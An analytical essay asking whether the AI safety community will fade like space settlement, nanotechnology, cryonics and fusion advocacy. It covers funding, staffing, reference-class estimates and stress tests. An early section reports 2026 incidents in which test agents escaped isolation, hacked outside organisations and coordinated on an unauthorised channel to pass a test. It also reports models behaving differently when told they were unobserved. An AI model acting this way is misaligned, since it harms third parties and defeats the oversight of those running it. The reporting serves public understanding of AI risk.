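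The complaint about AI was fair at the time but is less so now. Later in 2023 the Senate held a series of forums that included unions and civil rights groups, and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Despite these consultations, the companies still decide what to build and when to test it. In 2026 some of their tests harmed outside organisations that had not agreed to take part.

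### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got around the isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. METR's review found that roughly 700 agents, or separate running copies, attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised channel (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026).

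The agents were trying to pass the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their channel. Many agents already had the right answer but thought the grading program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had discovered that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. In all four cases, it had told the model that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The oldest case dated from January and had gone unnoticed for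 about seven months.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst.

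#### How the companies judged them

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the case a "warning shot" and the models' actions misaligned. It attributes those actions to training that had rewarded cheating, tasks with no acceptable way to give up, and agents that took on one another's goals.

Anthropic's judgement became harsher as it learned more. In July it described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote. Its researchers had since edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and rerun the model from various points in the record. Stronger evidence that the target was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless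 and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The other two models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. The model went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

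#### What sceptics made of them

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos saw the incidents in both companies' first disclosures as failures of containment that ordinary security practice could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. But the failed isolation would have done little harm if the models had stopped when they saw signs of a real target. McKerchar also wrote before Anthropic published its experiments, which are the best evidence that the models' behaviour was part of the problem.

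Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling agents "rogue" because the term hides managers' decisions. They worry that it will weaken the inquiries into OpenAI by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Their point about blame is strong, and it is compatible with the AI safety community's warning, which has always been partly about companies running systems they can't control.

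Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks alarmed commentators repeated the industry's own story about how powerful its products are. He says the agents were poorly restricted and followed a logical path rather than "cheating" or "hacking". But a logical path to a test answer can still involve breaking into someone's computers, and one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". The companies may like to seem powerful, but these disclosures also brought them investigations and delays.

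Other critics think more of the alarm is justified. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) attacks a viral description of the agents as secret "AI civilizations". He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also dislikes the language but agrees that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the security experts and the AI safety community. Many in that community see a crisis that will worsen as models learn to hide their reasoning.

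### What remains untested

The incidents support several parts of the AI warning. Models pursued a goal by harmful means that nobody had asked for, and their developers were slow to notice. OpenAI's agents also collected passwords and access that might be useful later, a modest example of instrumental convergence. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not predicted misbehaviour this serious. The incidents are much better evidence than Drexler had for grey goo, although *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited.

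But the companies had instructed these models to hack and had removed some of their safeguards. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found that its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise and did not try to hide what they had done. These four cases therefore give little support to the claim that an AI system will develop lasting aims of its own and deceive people to protect them. However, when researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

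The most serious claim, that a system more capable than people in every field could take control permanently, is as untested as grey goo. No such system exists, and fully testing the claim would mean letting the disaster happen. Researchers can test smaller steps towards it, but this is getting harder. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. It is unclear whether the lower rate is progress, because the newer models took the action only after writing that they were in a simulation. They were right, so nobody knows how they would behave if the target were real.

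## Whether four past cases can predict a fifth

It is tempting to conclude from these histories that the AI safety community will end up like the movements for space settlement, molecular manufacturing, cryonics and fusion. The argument runs as follows:

1. The AI safety community belongs with movements built on speculative technologies.
2. Such movements mostly stayed small, or larger institutions absorbed them.
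3. Features of the movements caused this, and not only the difficulty of the technologies.
4. The AI safety community shares those features.

So it will probably meet the same end.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known critics defend only parts of the argument from past cases. In a talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski compared fear of AI to a religion. He distinguished the inside view, which judges an argument on its merits, from the outside view, which considers who is making it and how they behave. If strangers in robes argue brilliantly that a UFO will land in two years, someone who can't refute them may still be right to conclude that they are a cult. Cegłowski thought the fear of superintelligent AI looked just as suspicious. It came with beliefs in nanotechnology, resurrection and the conquest of the galaxy, it was always urgent,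 and its believers needed money. He counted four ways in which it offered immortality, including the scanning of frozen heads.

The science journalist Adam Becker groups superintelligence and space settlement under one "ideology of technological salvation" in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he said that no science supports Silicon Valley's claims about either. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, Ball recalls the promises people made for nanotechnology thirty years ago and warns readers not to let Silicon Valley fool them again.

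These writers are arguing about whether the beliefs are true or harmful, which is different from forecasting what will happen to the people who hold them. Becker is worried because the believers have become so powerful. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* makes the comparison in its title but does not predict that AI will fail. It argues that the public picture of nanotechnology as tiny robots was wrong, while the science went into television screens and vaccines.

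The Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejected Cegłowski's reasoning in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It agreed that a strange idea deserves some initial suspicion, but argued that people who have heard the arguments should give little weight to how odd the idea's supporters look. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. According to dw2blog, Becker is right to complain about self-righteousness in Silicon Valley but attacks weak versions of the case for worrying about superintelligence.

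The Wright brothers are a convenient example, since most earlier inventors of flying machines failed to fly. Cegłowski's own opening story helps MIRI more. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They got their answer from calculations, not from the record of past doomsday prophets. Cegłowski attributes this to how well physicists understood nuclear reactions, and says nobody understands minds nearly as well. That is a good reason to use the outside view for AI, but anyone who does so still has to decide which past cases to compare AI with.

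### Choosing the comparison

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. The main reason to put AI safety in a class with the older movements is that they share people and ideas. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. He said that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that this later reversed. MIRI replies that beliefs can be separate even if the same people tend to hold them. Someone can think that aligning AI is important and that molecular nanotechnology will never work.

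If movements are classed by what they want, AI safety fits better with campaigns to restrain a technology or limit its harm.

**Nuclear arms control** began partly with physicists who had helped to build the bomb. Governments agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons in the 1970s, but even now only nine do. The rivalry between great powers makes this case a good match for AI, but a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, and no company was selling bombs to the public.

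Environmentalism was far larger than any of the older movements. Michaud (1986) cites a 1981 estimate of 20,000 American environmental groups with about four million supporters, more than ten times the membership of the space groups in 1984. The movement never had a single leader or organisation, and often won through coalitions. But many of its supporters could see and smell the pollution they were fighting, whereas the head of the National Space Institute complained in 1983 that his movement was arguing for something "abstract and future". People who warn about losing control of AI have had much the same difficulty.

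In 1974 a small group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions, which the US government turned into guidelines in 1976. The pause held, but it covered a small field that depended on public grants and had hardly anything to sell yet. The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017, which shows that it hoped to follow this precedent.

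*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses three more cases of restraint, based on research by Jeffrey Heninger: geoengineering (deliberate attempts to cool the planet), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. By his account, American safety oversight made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. But norms can collapse quickly. After a respected scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

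Korzekwa sees several problems with applying this to AI. Many researchers have already built careers on it, and a data centre that is training a dangerous model may look much like one that is updating a search engine. A single powerful system might also be enough to cause a global disaster, in which case even regulation as strict as that of nuclear power would be inadequate. His biggest doubt is whether anyone in the past cases was strongly tempted to defy the norms, since the benefits of these technologies would have been spread across society. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create.

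The project also looked specifically for technologies that people had held back from, so it can't show how often people hold back. A list of technologies that are still speculative has the opposite bias, because it leaves out every technology that arrived.

### What counts as failure

All four older movements have so far failed by their original goals, since there are no space colonies, assemblers, revived patients or fusion power stations. Whether they failed is less clear by other standards. L5 helped to keep the United States out of the Moon Treaty, and fusion's supporters got Congress to pass an Act. Each movement also has at least one organisation that has lasted for decades.

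Influence on other people's thinking is harder to measure. The science writer Trudy Bell concluded in 1982 that the space groups had failed by their own expectations. Michaud agreed that they had played no significant role in most major space decisions since 1972, but thought they had helped make O'Neill's ideas respectable. O'Neill had once been unable to get NASA headquarters' attention, but by the mid-1980s aerospace engineers were taking the use of lunar material seriously.

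The physicist Richard Jones gives a more dramatic example in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* (Soft Machines). In 2005 he spoke at a Foresight Institute gathering, where the believers in a coming technological transformation included some dot-com millionaires and the occasional congressman. Twenty years later, he writes, people with the same outlook had hundreds of billions of dollars and an ally in the vice-president. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reports that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. His evidence is off-the-record conversations that nobody else can check. Both writers dislike these ideas, so they have no reason to flatter their supporters, though critics sometimes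 exaggerate the power of what they oppose. If they are right, the wider family of ideas gained money and political influence, even though Jones sees almost no progress towards Drexler's machines.

Whether a movement looks like a failure also depends on when it is judged. Open Philanthropy traces neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, to a meeting of 26 scholars in 1938. An observer in the early 1960s would probably have called it a failure, because most Western governments were doing the opposite of what it recommended. By 1980, 42 years after the meeting, it was the dominant economic outlook in Britain and the United States. Cryonics has already had longer than that, and molecular manufacturing nearly as long, so their supporters can't defend them just by saying it is too early to judge.

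Absorption can also be a success. A survey published in 1983 found that only 4.3% of large American hospitals had an ethics committee. By 1985 the figure for hospitals was 60%, although the two surveys may not be comparable. Bioethicists needed a movement less once hospitals had made their work routine. If AI companies made good safety work routine, campaigners would lose their separate identity but gain most of what they wanted.

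### Hard technologies and badly run movements

A movement's fate may depend on both how hard its technology is and how well the movement behaves. To separate these effects, a researcher would need movements that behaved well with hard technologies and others that behaved badly with easier ones. Cryonics and molecular manufacturing both combined a very hard technology with early publicity and bad relations with scientists. Either factor could explain what happened to them, as Luke Muehlhauser accepted, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't help.

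Fusion comes closest to a well-behaved movement with a hard technology. Its advocates were respected physicists with billions in public money, and they still have no power station, which suggests that technical difficulty alone can be enough to prevent success. The best example of the opposite combination is the early aeroplane enthusiasts whom Joseph Corn compared with the space movement. Their hopes were at least as extravagant as O'Neill's, but aviation still flourished because aeroplanes worked.

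Some of Drexler's supporters blame the American scientific establishment for the lack of progress, and Becker quotes one as saying that $1 billion a year for a decade would have been enough. Jones thinks American scientists treated Drexler unfairly. But their quarrels didn't matter in Europe, Korea, Japan or China, and he argues that somebody there would have built the machines if it had been possible at that price. This is fairly strong evidence that the technology was the main obstacle, though other governments may have copied American priorities.

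A movement's faults are also a poor guide to whether its warnings are true. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That is a reason to distrust his dates, but the review adds that someone can be overconfident and "a serial doom-monger" and still be right.

Technical difficulty also affects AI safety differently. Drexler's movement fails if assemblers are too hard to build, but if superhuman AI turned out to be too hard to build, the disaster the AI safety community fears would not happen, though the community would lose its audience. The community could fail because such a system is too hard to control, or because companies and governments are too hard to persuade to wait until somebody can control it. The older movements provide little evidence about either problem.

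### The features they share

The AI safety community does share several features with the older movements:

- It relies heavily on a few rich donors.
- Its best-known founder writes mostly for the public.
- Some of its members' forecasts have named dates that were too early.
- It draws on a narrow section of society, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be its only way to win.

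Other similarities have faded. Prominent AI researchers now support the community, governments pay for some of its work, and it has working systems to test. In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could experiment on it with the technology of the time. That description was reasonable then, but Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated it approvingly in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

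AI safety has mostly lacked two kinds of support that helped successful movements, a weakness that the four older cases don't make obvious. Open Philanthropy thinks neoliberalism succeeded largely because its policies benefited big companies and wealthy people, who could pay to spread them. Environmentalism and animal advocacy had few such backers but grew through many small donors. Strict AI rules would cost much of the AI industry money, and AI safety's funding comes from a small group.

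A movement's features can change, however. In the 1970s, conservative lawyers in the United States set up public-interest law firms that achieved little. A 1980 report for one of their funders criticised almost the whole effort, including its dependence on local businessmen who dropped their principles when profits were at stake. Donors moved their money to new organisations, and the firms founded around 1990 did far better in the Supreme Court. A prediction based on the movement's features in 1979 would have been wrong.

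### A worked estimate

The simplest way to turn past cases into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that every movement in the class has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and it starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes in four cases, that is 1/6, or about 17%.

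Four cases leave a lot of uncertainty. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the true success rate is above *p* is (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.45, so four failures out of four are compatible with a success rate of nearly one in two. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very high and very low rates, lowers it from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10.

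Adding arms control, environmentalism and Asilomar as successes gives three successes in seven cases and raises the estimate to 4/9, or 44%. But this calculation uses a double standard. Arms control and environmentalism count as successes because they won treaties and laws, even though they have not abolished nuclear weapons or stopped climate change. The four older movements count as failures because they did not reach their full goals. The table shows how the estimate changes with the standard and the set of cases.

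| Cases | Standard of success | Successes | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older movements | Original goal | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Four older movements | A political victory | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Four older movements | An organisation that lasted | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| All seven | Original goal | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| All seven | Original goal for the older four, a political victory for the others | 3 of 7 | 44% |
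| All seven | A political victory | 5 of 7 | 67% |

The scores are debatable. In the table, L5 gets credit for a political victory over the Moon Treaty, although it had powerful allies, and Asilomar is the only case scored as having achieved its original goal.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent, apart from sharing the same *p*. Space settlement, molecular manufacturing and cryonics overlapped so much that a sceptic could count them as one case. That would leave two failures out of two, raising the estimate to 25% and the upper limit from 45% to 63%.

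The original list of four also depends on when someone makes it. In 1935 it would have included the rocket societies, whose members wanted to send people to the Moon and whom many scientists thought ridiculous. Astronauts landed there in 1969, mainly because governments had wanted missiles and then a victory in the Cold War. If the rocket societies count as a success by their original goal, one movement in five succeeded, and the estimate becomes 2/7, or 29%.

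## How durable the AI safety community is

The four older movements lasted only in some respects, so it helps to measure the durability of organisations, ideas and influence separately.

An organisation has lasted if, after ten years or more, it still exists and still spends most of its money on its original aim. Alcor passes this test. The Foresight Institute still exists but fails it, because it now spends more on AI safety than on anything else. A good measure of whether an idea has lasted is how many people work on it without the movement's money. Space colonies do fairly well by this measure, thanks to Jeff Bezos, and molecular manufacturing does badly. Influence lasts if governments and companies keep following a movement's advice after the people who first accepted it have left. In fusion's case, the government stopped following supporters' advice soon after President Carter and Mike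 McCormack, who sponsored the 1980 fusion Act, lost their elections.

### Staff

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work. Most of the organisations are too young for the ten-year test. Of the 69 technical groups in the 2025 list, 56 were founded in 2020 or later.

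McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess. The total leaves out researchers who spend only part of their time on safety. Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought dozens of organisations were missing, and one suggested the true technical figure might be 50 to 100% higher. But the non-technical list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly study harms that AI is already causing. About 135 of the 1,100 worked for the British, American and European Union governments.

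The number of people working on safety at AI companies is especially uncertain. McAleese counts 90 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, or 15% of the total. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working on AI's safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, gives Olson's figure as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15.

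The gap between the two estimates is so large that it probably comes mostly from different definitions of safety work, though companies also hired quickly in the time between them. Replacing McAleese's number for those four companies with Olson's raises the share of technical researchers who work for AI companies from 15% to about 42%.

### Money

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

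Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders, using public grant lists, job advertisements and some guesswork. Manifund is itself a small funder.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
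| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because Manifund adds together two Coefficient Giving funds, which cover slightly different work. The total counts some money twice, since a few of these funders give to each other. It leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety staff, and gifts in kind, such as the $250 million of computing power that the chip maker Nvidia has promised British researchers over five years.

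Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. Economists sometimes measure concentration by the effective number of funders, 1/Σ*s*², where *s* is each funder's share of the total. Thirteen equal funders would score 13, but these funders scored just under two in 2025 and score about three in 2026. The true 2026 number is probably lower, because Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn supplied the other $34 million.

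### Public support

Campaign groups rarely publish membership figures that outsiders can check, so protest size is a rough substitute. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer. Signing a petition takes less effort, and more than 100,000 people have signed a 2025 Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

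Far more people are uneasy about AI than have joined a group because of it. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Transformer cites a later NBC News poll in which AI had a lower net rating among voters (positive answers minus negative ones) than the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

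These polls measure dislike of AI in general, not support for the AI safety community. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, also cited by Transformer, threats to humanity's existence came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. That ranking may have changed since. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. However, Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on this risk. Public attention can also fade within weeks.

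### Five stress tests

#### AI progress stalls for ten years

Fusion had a comparable setback when the oil crisis eased. By Conn's figures, the American magnetic fusion budget peaked at about $450 million around 1984 and fell to about $220 million by the late 1990s. That is a drop of roughly 70% after inflation. The same drop would cut the total for the funders in Manifund's table from $1.85 billion to about $560 million, almost exactly what they gave in 2025.

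Fusion research survived partly because its supporters could present it as science. Ronald Reagan's officials thought industry should pay for demonstration projects. They cancelled or sharply cut most of those in solar, wind and shale oil, but kept fusion as long-term research. AI safety researchers could make a similar case, because the AI already in use would still need to be reliable and secure. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, already runs its AI safety grants under the name "Science of Trustworthy AI". People preparing specifically for superhuman AI would find it much harder to raise money.

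Conn also thinks fusion scientists made themselves vulnerable in the early 1990s by concentrating on one design, the tokamak. AI safety funders could make the same mistake by funding only work that depends on AI arriving soon. Coefficient Giving has a team planning for AI to arrive soon, but says most of its work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer.

Funding for AI safety could disappear faster than fusion's did. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. A long stall in AI progress would reduce the value of such shares while the public was losing interest in the risks.

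#### The main funder leaves

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. The movement brought much of the early talent and funding into AI safety. By September 2022, his Future Fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other causes. The fund's staff resigned the week of the collapse and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants.

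The Future Fund closed. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective-altruism organisations, agreed to pay about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate and later began spinning off its projects. The better-known AI safety research groups survived. McAleese's technical list has only three closures, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, the research side of MIRI, and a group at New York University whose head, Sam Bowman, had moved to Anthropic. None of these is easy to attribute to FTX's collapse. But someone making a list in 2025 could easily miss a small group that had folded two years earlier, and the list leaves out people who never entered the field because a grant fell through.

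Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reduced the harm from FTX's collapse by inviting applications from people who had lost FTX funding. If Coefficient Giving left, no other funder would be large enough to do the same. The other 12 funders expect to give about $850 million in 2026. Without the OpenAI Foundation, which has no application process for AI safety grants and had published no list of them by November, the total is about $600 million, still slightly more than all 13 gave in 2025.

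The field would therefore be about as well funded as it was a year earlier, but its organisations have grown since then. Coefficient Giving has encouraged them to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power. It recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Grants of that length would give organisations time to look for other donors, but few donors could give that much.

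#### Governments or companies absorb the work

When the US government began funding nanotechnology, the field flourished, but almost none of the money went to Eric Drexler's proposal. Something similar may be happening in academic research on AI safety. Safety papers made up 8.3% of papers accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, up from 0.3% in 2019, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers has a traceable connection to a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with five out of nine in 2019.

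This is a great success by the measure for ideas, because most of the authors don't depend on the movement. But only part of their work addresses what the community worries about most. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Companies have commercial reasons to want both. Only 34 papers are about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and nine are about controlling systems that nobody trusts. Conference papers are an imperfect guide, since much of the work on deception and control appears in reports and on blogs. Most of the interpretability work could also help to detect deception, whereas research on carbon nanotubes did little for assemblers.

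The companies are also setting up their own institutions. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to start a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027. Such a body could make good practice routine, as hospital ethics committees did for bioethics, but it could also let companies choose the tests they have to pass.

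Some researchers inside the companies still speak out. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within one week in February. Others have spoken up while staying. About 1,337 employees of AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, signed a statement to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In September, researchers told Huo (2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*) that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind.

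The AI safety community now has some money to hire people back from AI companies, which Drexler's supporters never had. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, whom Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier hired as its chief scientist. Coefficient Giving also thinks many people at AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and in September it began a programme to find and fund them.

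#### The cause becomes partisan

Conn recalls that after the Republicans won Congress in 1994, climate change became so contentious that fusion scientists could not use it to argue for funding. As of late 2026, AI safety had not become a partisan issue in this way. Both parties had politicians who wanted AI rules, and the community funded candidates from both. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, published less than three weeks before the midterms, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported that Leading the Future, the main political committee opposed to AI regulation, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. They also reported that the Super Intelligence Force, a federal body set up under a Republican administration, had commissioned a report on risks that included losing control of models.

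AI safety could become a partisan issue. Some of the loudest critics of AI companies are on the left, and in February Senator Bernie Sanders visited MIRI to talk to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Democrats also did well in November. If they made AI regulation one of their main causes, Republicans might start to oppose it just because Democrats supported it. Such a split might help some organisations raise money, because political donors give more when they are angry. But it would harm the community's influence, which would then depend on how well one party did.

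#### Highly capable AI arrives soon

None of the older movements can serve as a guide here, because none of them saw its central goal achieved. The L5 Society planned to hold one last meeting after the first colony opened, but nobody knows what else it would have done.

If AI that could outperform people at most work arrived within a few years, an organisation's ability to last for decades would matter much less than what it could do immediately. If the chance of arrival is *h* each year, money saved for *n* years has a (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of being spent before the AI arrives. At 10% a year, money saved for ten years has only about a 35% chance. Coefficient Giving similarly says that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Alcor, by contrast, expects to store bodies for a century or more, so it has to live off its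 investment income.

Planning for AI to arrive soon conflicts with planning for it to take longer. A community that spends everything on the next three years will have little left if AI takes fifteen, which is the best argument for funders who make longer commitments. One such funder is the German investor Jan Beckers, who in September promised €50 million over three to seven years.

If companies could reliably control the AI once it arrived, much of the community could disband or, like the March of Dimes after the polio vaccine, find another cause. It seems at least as likely that the AI would arrive without either a disaster or convincing proof of safety. People would then go on arguing about the danger, and the same organisations would still have work to do.

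### Who would keep it going through bad years

In 1989 the sociologist Verta Taylor used the word "abeyance" for a period when a movement has little support but a small, committed core keeps it alive. She studied American feminism between the 1940s and the 1960s, when it seemed to have died out. The National Woman's Party, a small group led by the veteran suffragist Alice Paul, kept lobbying for an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution. When feminism revived in the 1960s, the party could offer new activists a ready-made demand, contacts in Congress and lobbying experience. Congress passed the amendment in 1972, but too few states ratified it by the deadline.

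Taylor found that such groups tend to be exclusive and centrally controlled, with members who stay for decades, a strong sense of purpose and a rich social life of their own. The habits that helped the National Woman's Party survive also made it hard to join. Its members were mostly white, well-off and ageing, and they had bad relations with other women's organisations.

MIRI is the obvious candidate to play this part in AI safety. It has already survived years when few people took it seriously. Its staff hold strong beliefs, and their sympathisers can meet on the website LessWrong. The insularity that experts complained about to McLean would matter less in a period of abeyance, when there would be few newcomers to put off. But MIRI now focuses on winning an international halt to AI development, and may be unable to preserve the technical research that a revival would need.

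University researchers could do that part better. McAleese's list includes about 15 active university groups with around 125 staff, roughly a fifth of the technical staff it counts. Many of their professors have tenure, so they could keep teaching and publishing if donors left, though with fewer assistants. But as the closures at Oxford and New York University show, a university can shut an institute and a company can hire its head.

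The fastest-growing organisations are less suitable. BlueDot Impact, which trains people and gives small grants, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and planned to reach about 50 within a year. A group with those plans needs a steady supply of recruits and donations. Safety teams at AI companies would probably last as long as their employers found them useful. METR has independence and experience but would have little to do without access to new models.

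Volunteers may be harder to discourage than employees because they have no salary to lose. That would favour PauseAI, but it is young, and nobody knows whether its supporters would keep their enthusiasm through ten quiet years better than the L5 Society's did.

### Mass movement or expert group

Many of the community's early leaders avoided publicity because they worried that talking about superhuman AI would encourage someone to build it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did help inspire the founding of OpenAI. Some campaigners now want to seek publicity instead. Transformer interviewed several of them, along with the commentator Anton Leicht, who disagrees with them.

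Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will pass laws on AI no matter who takes part, and that the groups that do take part will shape them. People who worry about extinction will always have less money than AI companies, so they need allies with votes. McCoy thinks the people AI is already harming will fight hardest, and that protests about jobs, surveillance and data centres will draw far larger crowds than protests about superintelligence. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, accepts that campaigners may have to take "side roads" to reach their goal.

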